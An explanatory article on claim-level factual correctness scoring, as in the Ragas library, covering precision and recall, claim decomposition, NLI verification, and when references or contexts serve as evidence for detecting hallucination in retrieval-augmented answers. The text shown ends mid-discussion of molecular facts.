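# Claim-level factual correctness scoring of context-based answers and its use in detecting hallucination

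## What is measured, and the terms needed to follow it

Factual correctness is a score for how closely a language model's answer agrees, statement by statement, with an answer that people have already accepted as correct. To compute it, a program has a language model rewrite both answers as lists of short statements. The program then checks which statements on each list the other answer supports, and turns the counts into a number between 0 and 1. Ragas, an open-source library for testing applications built on language models, includes a metric with this name. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists it, with a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet the entries. Some developers also treat a low score as a sign of hallucination, which loosely means that the model made something up. Whether this is justified depends on what the answer should have been based on.

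### Answers drawn from a supplied text

A context-based question is one that the model should answer from a supplied text, called the context, rather than from memory. A user may paste in the context, or software may fetch it by a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the library, Es, James and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for using RAG: a model has no information about events after its training, and even the largest models are poor at memorising facts that rarely appear in their training texts.

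Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure formally in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A search component takes the user's question *x* and returns a fixed number of passages *r* from an external collection. The program adds these passages to the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on *x*, *r* and all the tokens before it.

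When a model is given retrieved passages, its training still shapes every token, so an answer can mix information from training with information from the passages without showing which is which. The passages may also be wrong, incomplete or irrelevant. Fadeeva and colleagues cite evidence that models grow more confident in a statement once it appears in the retrieved text, whether or not it is true.

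An invented case, small enough to work through by hand, shows the texts involved:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Context | The library opened in 1932. It was closed for repairs from 2018 to 2021. Entry is free, and on Saturdays there are tours for 5 euros. |
| Question | When was it closed and what does a visit cost? |
| Reference | It was closed from 2018 to 2021. Entry is free. Tours cost 5 euros. |
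| Response | It was closed from 2018 to 2021 for repairs. Entry is free. Tours cost 8 euros. |

The response is the answer the model under test produced, and the reference is the answer accepted as correct. The response includes a reason for the closure that is not in the reference, and it gives the price of a tour as 8 euros instead of 5.

### Context, reference and world

Someone checking an answer like this can compare it with the context, the reference, or the world, meaning established knowledge outside both texts. Usually all three agree and the choice goes unnoticed.

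Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination, give an example in which it matters. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, and Bang and colleagues still count it as a hallucination, because it contradicts the text the model had to use. Now suppose that the question is simply where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and that the test set also holds a reference answer from 2022, "Tokyo", which nobody has updated. Each of the three possible answers then passes exactly one check:

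| Response | Against the context (Cape Town) | Against the reference (Tokyo) | Against the world (Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | agrees | disagrees | disagrees |
| Tokyo | disagrees | agrees | disagrees |
| Paris | disagrees | disagrees | agrees |

A faulty reference is not far-fetched. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a well-known benchmark.

Researchers disagree about which of these mismatches to call hallucination. Bang and colleagues define it as a conflict with the model's input or its training data. They treat factuality as a separate problem because it needs an authority outside the model to settle what is true. By their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 and which answers "Tokyo" is out of date but not hallucinating. Fadeeva and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. They say that a statement that goes beyond the retrieved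 passages should not count as a hallucination if it is true, and that false claims matter more than unfaithful ones when checking RAG answers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls both kinds hallucination. Its example of a "faithfulness hallucination" is a summary claiming that the FDA, the American drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports an approval in 2019. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality, and notes that a benchmark's definition of hallucination determines what it measures.

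The dispute is partly about wording, and a simple way to handle it is to name the evidence each time. Hallucination is content that the chosen evidence does not support, so "hallucination against the context" is a different finding from "hallucination against the world". The faithfulness score is the share of a response's claims that the context supports, and the factual correctness score measures the response's agreement with the reference.

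Ideally, claims would be checked against the world, but this takes the most work. When Fadeeva and colleagues built a dataset of claims from RAG answers, they first had a version of GPT-4o with web search label each claim. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. People therefore had to check all of the "false" and "unverifiable" labels by hand, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on one model's answers. A reference allows such work to be done once, in advance, but it contains only what somebody selected. The reference for the library, for example, omits the repairs, though they are in the context.

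### Precision, recall and F1

A response can disappoint by containing things it should not, or by lacking things it should contain. Precision and recall keep those two failures apart. Suppose a shopper with a list of ten items comes home with eight, and six of the eight are on the list. Precision is the share of what the shopper brought that belongs there, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the list that the shopper covered, 6/10 or 0.6. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

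F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the shopper this gives 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A shopper who brings back only one item, a correct one, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The F1 is then 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

Applying this to texts requires choosing what counts as an item. Factual correctness uses claims, while the older approach, which takes less computation, uses words.

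### Why shared words are a poor guide to facts

BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, both score a text by the words or word sequences it shares with a reference. ROUGE-L, a common variant, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this series divided by the length of the response, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Studies of hallucination have often labelled a response as hallucinated when its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3.

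*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a critique of that habit, collects cases where it goes wrong. In one, a model was asked how many episodes a television season had and answered "23 episodes", when the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. In another, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. The reference was just "1813", so recall is perfect but precision is 1/12, and the correct answer fails with an F1 of 0.15. The library's tour price is an error of the first kind, with one word changed in a four-word sentence.

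The effect on whole test sets can be large. *The Illusion of Progress* tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 3,610 real search queries. The ROUGE threshold counted 7.8% of the answers as correct, while an LLM judge, a language model that grades the whole answer in one step, accepted 39.0%. When the prompt included five sample answers of a word or so each, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9% and the judge's fell to 35.8%. The samples made the model's answers look more like the references without adding to its knowledge.

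The study also compared both methods with human graders on 200 answers. Agreement with the graders was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE, but the researchers picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary answers. Over the full test sets, ROUGE ranked an answer that the judge accepted above one that the judge rejected about 88% of the time for one model and 83% for the other. This was the best result among five automatic metrics; BLEU reached 62% and 68%. Word overlap therefore carries some information about short answers, but it fails on changed numbers and longer phrasings, which a factual check has to get right.

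### Claims, and how one text supports another

A claim is one statement that a reader can judge supported or unsupported on its own, such as "Entry is free". A whole sentence is often too big to judge as one unit. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT held 4.4 separate pieces of information on average, and that in 40% of sentences some pieces were supported and others were not. A grader who gives such a sentence a single verdict must either reject the supported pieces along with the unsupported ones or use a vague label like "partly supported", on which graders tend to disagree. Rewriting a text as a list of claims is called claim decomposition, and the user of a metric can change how finely the text is divided.

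Matching words will not do for claims either, since "the building reopened in 2021" and "it was closed until 2021" say much the same thing. The replacement is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how the truth of one text bears on the truth of another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked about 2,500 online workers to write new captions for photographs they could not see, going only by an existing caption. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave one example for each of the three labels:

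- Entailment, where the second text is definitely true if the first is: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, where it might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, where it is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

In claim-level scoring, the first text is the evidence, either the context or the reference, and the second is a single claim. The model that gives the verdict is called the verifier. It may be a classifier trained on such pairs or a general language model prompted for the task. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence entails it, so a claim that adds a detail the evidence doesn't address is scored the same as one the evidence contradicts.

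The labels are less clear-cut than the dog example suggests. Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%, and agreement was weakest on neutral. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both are about one boat, but the two are compatible if they are about different boats. NLI also doesn't always improve on counting words. In the comparison from *The Illusion of Progress*, SummaC, a metric for summaries built on NLI, ranked answers correctly about 78% of the time, behind ROUGE. This may be partly because many of those answers were only a few words long. A date on its own is not a statement, so it gives an inference model little to judge.

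### From FActScore to the Ragas metric

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the FActScore method, traces the practice of scoring texts by small units of information to work on summaries from 2004. Min and colleagues applied it to long model-written answers. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people, had annotators correct an automatic split of the text into "atomic facts", and had other annotators check each fact against English Wikipedia. Their measure, FActScore, is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

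Min and colleagues deliberately chose to measure whether a named source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and later metrics have done the same. They stated that the score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They also acknowledged that it measures only precision, so a model that writes three safe facts about a person can score higher than one that writes thirty and gets two wrong.

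Later in 2023, Es and colleagues applied the same method to RAG, checking answers against the retrieved context instead of Wikipedia. They prompt a language model to split the answer into statements, then prompt it again to decide, yes or no, whether the context supports each one. Faithfulness is the number of supported statements divided by the total. They designed the score to work without a reference answer, because teams building a RAG system usually have none. In pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, faithfulness favored the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10. The pairs were fairly easy, though, because ChatGPT wrote one answer with access to the page and the other without it.

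The library added comparison with a reference as a separate score, "answer correctness", in version 0.0.17, according to Safety's *Ragas*, a security company's copy of the release notes. The score is a weighted average of an F1 over statements and the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The default weights are 0.75 for the F1 and 0.25 for the similarity, according to Ragas' *Metrics*. In the example from Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, the reference is that Einstein was born in Germany in 1879, and the answer is that he was born in Spain in 1879. Only the year matches, so the F1 is 0.5. The sentences are nearly identical, however, so their embeddings will be close. If the similarity came out at 0.9, the combined score would be 0.60, and the wrong country would lower it less than it lowers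 the F1. The current edition of Ragas' *Answer Correctness* still documents this score.

The factual correctness metric does not use embeddings. According to Ragas' guide to the metric, *Factual Correctness*, a language model splits the response and the reference into claims, and natural language inference (NLI) determines how much they overlap. The score is F1 by default, but the user can choose precision or recall instead. Safety lists the metric among the changes leading up to version 0.2.0, which Ragas announced about a year after opening the library's code in mid-2023. The package's download page now offers version 0.4.3.

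Factual correctness takes only the response and the reference as inputs, whereas faithfulness takes the question, the response and the retrieved passages. Because factual correctness doesn't use the context, the same code would also score a quiz answer that a model gave entirely from memory. The people who use the metric choose to restrict it to context-based questions, and they need to justify that choice on other grounds because the formula doesn't.

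## Choosing which questions to score and which text to score against

A test set for a language model often mixes questions about a supplied document with requests for opinions, open-ended tasks and multiple-choice items. Scoring factual correctness only on the context-based questions is a design choice, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. A supplied text is bounded, so a checker can decide whether it supports a claim.
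2. A single reference can contain everything that a correct answer needs.
3. Adding something that the text does not support is a fault.
4. Models are more likely to hallucinate on these questions than on others.

The first three are true of only some context-based questions. Little evidence supports the fourth in this general form, although some context-based questions are plainly risky.

### Questions that do not suit the metric

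The correct response to a multiple-choice question is a letter, such as "B", which is not a claim. A program could replace the letter with the option's text, but comparing the letter with an answer key takes less work and requires no interpretation.

Yes/no questions have a similar problem. *SyllabusQA* (Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan, 2024) collected 5,078 questions and answers about 63 university course syllabi and cut the references for yes/no questions down to one word. It scored responses with a metric much like factual correctness, using GPT-4 for both the splitting and the checking. On the yes/no questions, GPT-4 with syllabus search got an F1 of 0.466, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset's own answers got 0.811, presumably because it had learned to stop after one word. Fernandez and colleagues suspect that these questions exaggerate GPT-4's shortfall.

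An opinion question has no accepted answer to serve as the reference. A test author could write one, but the score would then measure agreement with the author. Open-ended questions can be scored if the document gives a definite answer. *WeQA* (2024), a test of RAG systems on wind-energy documents, used Ragas' older answer correctness score and found lower scores on questions it calls "rhetorical", for which the documents give no definite answer. It also found higher scores on open questions than on yes/no questions.

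Some published benchmarks select questions in a comparable way but use their own scoring methods. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests models on documents about a simulated world. Its hallucination figures leave out questions that combine information from several documents, because a wrong total may come from bad arithmetic rather than misreading. The documents don't support a wrong total, so it is still a hallucination against the context by the definition used so far, but excluding these questions makes the cause of an error easier to identify.

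*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google benchmarks. One of them, FACTS Grounding, tests long answers based on a document. Its prompt writers had instructions to avoid tasks that required creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logic, or interpreting the author's tone and intentions.

### How far a supplied text settles the answer

Anyone can decide whether the library's three-sentence description supports "Tours cost 8 euros", but deciding whether a claim is true of the world takes far more work, as the weak "false" labels from GPT-4o with web search showed. This is a good reason to use context-based questions when scoring faithfulness, which uses the context as its evidence. It is a weaker reason when scoring factual correctness, because a reference limits what has to be checked just as well when the question has no context. For example, FACTS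 Parametric, another of the four Google benchmarks, asks models to say from memory who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and their answers can be compared with the reference answer, Tommy Morgan.

A context helps factual correctness scoring indirectly, by determining what the reference should contain and letting a reviewer check the reference against it. Without a context, test writers need other ways to settle and check the reference. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues accepted only questions with one distinct answer that either never changes or is tied to a date in the question, and had three people verify every question-answer pair.

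Whether one reference can cover the correct answer is something researchers can measure, by asking two people the same question about the same text. Fernandez and colleagues had an experienced college instructor answer about a fifth of their test questions, then compared those answers with the ones that crowd workers had written. Overall the F1 between the two sets of human answers was 0.685. It varied a great deal with the type of question:

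| What the question asks for | F1 between two human answers |
|---|---|
| One fact stated in the syllabus | 0.833 |
| Yes or no | 0.802 |
| Several stated facts | 0.734 |
| Something the syllabus does not contain | 0.720 |
| A conclusion that takes one step of reasoning | 0.486 |
| A summary of several passages | 0.412 |
| A conclusion that takes several steps | 0.374 |

All of these are context-based questions. Two people mostly write down the same facts when the syllabus states the answer. But when they have to reason or summarise, each person's answer contains less than half of what the metric requires to count the two as equivalent, even though both may be good answers. Human error explains some of this gap, since the crowd workers did not know the courses and the syllabi averaged eight pages. Even so, whether the text states the answer looks like a better test for including a question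 than whether the question comes with a text.

Whether an unsupported addition is a fault depends on what the model was told to do. In FACTS Grounding, the model is told to use only the document, so outside information breaks a rule even when it is true. Fernandez and colleagues want short answers because irrelevant facts may distract students. Neither reason applies to a customer-service assistant whose users welcome background information. In that case, it is more sensible to follow Fadeeva and colleagues, who do not count a true addition as a hallucination.

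### Whether hallucination is likelier with a context

The claim about risk can mean that a model makes more unsupported statements when it is given a text than when it answers the same question without one. It can also mean that context-based questions are harder, as a group, than other questions.

The clearest way to test the first meaning is to keep the questions fixed and remove the text, as Fernandez and colleagues did. Llama 2 70B, an open model used without special training, had a precision of 0.129 when given only the question and 0.261 when also given five passages from the syllabus. For Llama 2 13B, after training on the dataset, precision rose from 0.312 to 0.602. On average, the share of that model's claims that the reference did not support fell from about 69% to 40%. These gains are not surprising, because a model cannot reliably give the exam dates of a course it has no information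 about. They are weak evidence of how much the text would help with questions that a model could answer from memory.

Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models with a document and from memory, but on different questions. Eleven of the 15 scored higher with the document. That seems to contradict the claim about risk, until one separates wrong answers from refusals to answer. Subtracting correct and declined answers from 100% leaves roughly the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer from memory:

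| Model | Fails FACTS Grounding | Answers wrongly from memory | Declines from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 22.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | 31.0% | 13.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.9% | 55.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 64.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.7% | 16.4% | 67.6% |

GPT-5 mini made few false statements from memory because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions. Counting only wrong answers would suggest that providing a document harms GPT-5 mini, helps Gemini 2.5 Flash, and makes no difference for GPT-5.

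The questions also distort the comparison. Cheng and colleagues kept a memory question only if five open models had all failed it, which raises error rates. The document tasks call for long answers, which can contain more errors than a name or a date. These figures date from December 2025, and newer models have since replaced all those in the table, but the two columns would be just as hard to compare today.

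Figures called "hallucination rates" need the same care. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, runs a benchmark of hard questions with no context and no search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all questions. The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which lets readers calculate the share of all questions that newer models answered incorrectly.

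According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Both sets of models had instructions, or at least a scoring incentive, to decline when unsure. None of these percentages measures the share of document-based answers that contain an unsupported claim.

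Hallucination rates measured with a context can also change with the choice of documents and the labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models still often add unsupported or contradictory information even when the context is relevant. Their employer, Vectara, has published a leaderboard of such errors since 2023, and later introduced a larger and much harder set of documents to challenge newer models. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) revised the annotations of RAGTruth, a collection of labelled RAG answers, and marked hallucinations in 676 cases where the original annotators had marked none.

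The risk rises sharply when the context is wrong or lacks the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small open models passages containing a planted false answer. Of the models' 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% gave another wrong answer, and 4.3% were right. With the correct passage, the models matched the expected answer on 53% to 73% of the same questions.

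Missing information can have an equally large effect. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* includes questions about people and things that appear nowhere in its documents, so any specific answer must be invented. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, invented answers to 96.3% of these questions when given 128,000 tokens of documents.

Both results come from small models, and hallucination rates depend on the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), systems built on the small Llama 3 8B had the highest hallucination rates on questions that asked for an explanation of legal rules. On questions about explicit legal facts, systems built on GPT models had low rates on two legal datasets, regardless of which search method supplied the passages, while the rates of systems built on open models varied more with the search method and dataset.

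A team has two good reasons to concentrate on context-based questions, whether or not models make more mistakes when they have a text. Hallucination is easier to detect in these answers because the evidence is at hand. (For the same reason, a team that checks only these answers will find more hallucinations in them, even if they are no more common.) Hallucination may also do more harm there. A student who asks a course assistant for an exam date will act on the answer, and someone reviewing a reactor design needs to trace each statement to the file.

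### Reference or context as the evidence

When a question has both a context and a reference, an evaluator has to choose which to check the claims against, and researchers have used each. *RefChecker* (2024), a tool for finding unsupported claims, distinguishes questions with no context, questions with retrieved passages that may include irrelevant material, and questions with an accurate text in the prompt. It checks claims against the context when there is one.

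*Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering* (2021) counted an answer as factual if at least one passage entailed it, and as correct if the answer and the reference entailed each other. Requiring entailment in both directions kept an answer from passing as correct if it left something out or added something. Factual correctness makes a similar two-way comparison, but claim by claim, so an answer can be partly right.

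The context is the natural evidence for finding hallucination. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that if the context is accurate, checking for content that contradicts the context or cannot be verified from it will also catch factual errors. However, contexts are long, and every claim has to be checked against them. Fernandez and colleagues write that ideally they would have given GPT-4 the whole syllabus, but they used the short reference because of the cost.

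Fernandez and colleagues then tested how much it mattered to score against only the reference instead of the full syllabus. They scored responses to 10% of the test questions, about 110, both ways. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for precision and 0.74 for recall, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. They conclude that the reference is a good proxy for the syllabus.

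That conclusion is fair for comparing systems over hundreds of questions, but more doubtful for judging a single answer. Squaring the correlations shows that the two sets of scores share about 68% of their variation for precision and 54% for recall, so many individual answers must have received noticeably different scores. A constant gap between the scores also doesn't affect the correlation. If every response scored 0.2 lower against the reference than against the syllabus, the correlation would still be perfect, but a rule that flags every score below 0.5 would flag more answers. When the syllabus is the standard for recall, it is also unclear which facts a response should have to cover, because no good answer repeats all eight pages.

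#### When the reference is incomplete

References also contain mistakes. An independent expert reviewed a sample of the SyllabusQA references for Fernandez and colleagues and judged that 82% were entirely relevant and supported by the syllabus, and 77% contained all the information the question required. Annotators had overlooked passages, and some syllabi and answers were ambiguous.

A response loses precision when it includes a fact that the reference omits, and it loses recall when it leaves out something in the reference that the syllabus doesn't support. In the library example, the words "for repairs" lower precision just as the wrong price does, although the context supports "for repairs" and contradicts the price.

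Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, report a striking case. They wrote 200 questions about two chapters, 512 pages in all, of the safety analysis report for a NuScale nuclear plant. Their own system searches the document step by step until it judges that it has enough evidence. They compared it with five other retrieval systems, using the same language model to write all the answers, and scored the results with Ragas:

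| System | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| PageIndex | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| RAPTOR | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| HippoRAG | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| LightRAG | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Jeon and colleagues' system | 0.93 | 0.42 |

In the best system, the retrieved text supported an average of 93% of the claims in each answer, and a panel of three LLM judges accepted 81% of the answers, but factual correctness was only 0.42. Counting the shortfall from 1.0 as hallucination would give a rate of 58%. Jeon and colleagues attribute only two of the 38 rejected answers to hallucination.

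They attribute the low score to factual correctness requiring an exact match with the wording of the reference, which would penalise paraphrase. But the formula in the OECD catalogue counts supported claims, not matching words. A working verifier will accept a paraphrase because it entails the original.

Their own example involves something other than paraphrase. The question concerned the plant's steam generator. The response described a vertical, helical, once-through steam generator with 1,380 tubes. The reference described a helical coil steam generator integrated within the reactor pressure vessel. Jeon and colleagues say that both descriptions are correct, and they may well be, but they state different facts. One plausible way to split them is:

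| Claim | In the response | In the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The steam generator is helical | yes | yes |
| It is vertical | yes | no |
| It is a once-through design | yes | no |
| It has 1,380 tubes | yes | no |
| It is inside the reactor pressure vessel | no | yes |

The reference supports one of the response's four claims, so precision is 0.25. The response covers one of the reference's two claims, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.33. These scores accurately measure how little the two answers have in common, and are misleading only if read as the share of the response that is true.

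Elsewhere Jeon and colleagues give a second explanation, which fits the metric better: each reference records only one perspective on the question. They mention a ceiling of about 0.42 for all methods. The scores do lie close together, between 0.30 and 0.42, while faithfulness ranges from 0.28 to 0.93, as one would expect if the references limited every system's score. But nobody has measured the ceiling, which would require scoring a second expert's answers to the same questions against the references, as was done to get the 0.685 for SyllabusQA. Jeon and colleagues also report only the combined score, so it is unclear whether their answers mostly omitted claims in the references or added extra ones.

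Another of their examples suggests that extra claims are part of the problem. The reference gives the volume of the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the reactor, as 578 cubic feet. The system gave the same figure and added that the cylindrical section is 487 cubic feet. Faithfulness was 1.00, but with only one of the two claims supported by the reference, precision would be 0.5 and F1 0.67. Questions about plain facts had the lowest average factual correctness of the three types Jeon and colleagues used, at 0.35, while questions that asked for a comparison averaged 0.49. So a question that asks for a single stated fact can still get a low score if the system tends to add information the question didn't ask for.

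#### Making the reference less narrow

Test authors can reduce this problem by listing more facts than one ideal answer would contain. FACTS Multimodal, Google's benchmark for questions about images, gives each question a list of facts and marks some as essential. A response has to include the essential facts and must not contradict anything on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. It can include extra information as long as that information is correct. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it called the artist's signature white, which contradicted a non-essential fact on the list, that the text is black.

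For the steam generator question, this method would not penalise the tube count. The response would still fall short if the test author had marked the generator's position inside the reactor vessel as essential. That seems right, because the question would then be partly about position. The drawback is that someone has to decide which facts matter for each question.

Switching to the context as evidence also removes the penalty for true additions that the context supports, but it gives credit to answers that repeat the context's errors. In the experiment with planted falsehoods, the 59.6% of answers that repeated the false passage would count as faithful, though they would fail a comparison with a correct reference. Like FActScore, faithfulness also measures only precision, so a model that answers a question about tour prices with "The library opened in 1932" gets a perfect score. Evaluators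 who have both the context and a reference therefore often compute both scores.

### Matching the metric to the question

The choice comes down to what the question asks for and which text a checker can rely on.

| Question | Evidence available | Suitable metric |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for facts that the context states | Context and a checked reference | Factual correctness, together with faithfulness |
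| Asks for an explanation or summary of the context | Context, and a reference that is one of several good answers | Faithfulness, plus a check for essential facts if someone has listed them |
| Asks about a context for which nobody has written a reference | Context only | Faithfulness |
| Comes with retrieved passages that may be false | A reference written from a reliable source | Factual correctness; faithfulness alone would accept repeated errors |
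| Asks for something the context does not contain | Knowledge that the answer is missing | Share of responses that invent an answer instead of declining |
| Asks for a total or other calculation from several documents | The correct value | Comparison with that value, reported separately from misreadings |
| Asks for a short fact from memory | A reference with one unambiguous answer | Shares of correct, wrong and declined answers |
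| Multiple choice or yes/no | Answer key | Exact match |
| Asks for an opinion or creative writing | No accepted answer | Human graders or an LLM judge with stated criteria; not a factual score |

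## Splitting the response and the reference into claims

Ragas uses one prompt to split a text into claims and another to judge them, and users can replace either prompt. The verifier judges only the extracted claims, so a false statement in the response that isn't extracted cannot lower the score.

Decomposition takes four steps, though many programs fold them into a single prompt: select the sentences that state something checkable, rewrite them so that each can stand alone, split them, and compare the resulting list with the original text. For the library example, the lists are:

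| Claims in the response | Claims in the reference |
|---|---|
| It was closed from 2018 to 2021. | It was closed from 2018 to 2021. |
| It was closed for repairs. | |
| Entry is free. | Entry is free. |
| Tours cost 8 euros. | Tours cost 5 euros. |

All three sentences of the response state facts, so they all stay. Only the first needs splitting, because its dates could be right even if its reason is wrong.

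The response, the reference and the question all use the word "it", and only the context mentions a library. The metric doesn't use the context, so the splitter (the language model that writes the claims) has nothing to replace the pronoun with. This does no harm here, because both answers are plainly about the same building. A splitter with access to the context could write "The library was closed from 2018 to 2021". But adding words to a claim only helps if the evidence contains them too, and a strict verifier might reject this claim because the reference doesn't mention a library.

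### Selecting what can be checked

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research program that uses separate prompts for selection, disambiguation and splitting. Claimify takes a question and an answer, divides the answer into sentences, and passes each sentence to a language model along with some of the sentences around it. In the selection step, the model keeps the sentence, keeps only its checkable part, or drops it. For example, it removes the phrase "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, but keeps the figure. It drops a tip about using public transport.

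People don't fully agree on what is checkable. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot and found a factual claim in 63% of them. Metropolitansky and Larson measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators discussed their disagreements.

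Claimify's selection rule suits fact-checking against the world, but it is too strict for many context-based answers. One of its test sentences stated that logging, mining and other human activities threaten certain organisms, which may not survive much longer without conservation. Claimify kept the threats and removed the forecast as speculation. If the model were summarising a conservation report, however, a verifier could easily check the forecast against the report. Similarly, the recommendation "Restart the router before calling support" is not straightforwardly true or false of the world, but anyone can check whether it is in the manual. A selection prompt borrowed from general fact-checking could therefore remove invented advice before the verifier checks it.

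### Making each claim stand alone

Claimify uses its second prompt to detect two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity means it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to, as with "they" or "next year". Structural ambiguity means the grammar allows more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each.

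Claimify then prompts the language model to judge whether readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and the surrounding sentences. If the text describes Company A as building solar panels and Company B as reducing the water use of farms, readers probably would agree, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to state that reading. If the text only describes both companies as environmental pioneers, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

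When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it discards the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model. One discarded item mentions the announcement of a winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018. Taniguchi may have made the announcement or designed the project. The date is the same either way, but it goes unchecked. For a fact-checker, skipping a sentence is better than checking something the author didn't mean. A team looking for hallucination should count these sentences separately, since otherwise a vague response will have fewer claims that can fail.

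When Claimify adds information from the question or neighbouring sentences, it usually puts the addition in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reviewer can then tell which words weren't in the original sentence.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that nobody can reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a search might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and lead to a verdict of false. In their test, a language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and a search gathers evidence for each version. The missing context counts as a problem if the verdicts differ or if the evidence for the short version doesn't support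 the full one. About 80.5% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with 78% to 79% for three other methods, so roughly one claim in five failed with every method. When the evidence is a fixed text, no search is needed, and the only check is whether that text supports the short version but not the full one.

Too little context is most dangerous when the evidence covers several similar things. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a claim that "Ann Jansson", a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A document about someone else with that name can support the claim. They propose adding just enough detail to identify the subject, such as "the Swedish footballer", and call the result a molecular fact. If several details would identify the subject, the splitter should choose the one that the largest number of relevant documents would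 confirm. For a player named Jason Martin, for example, "rugby player" is better than the name of a former club.

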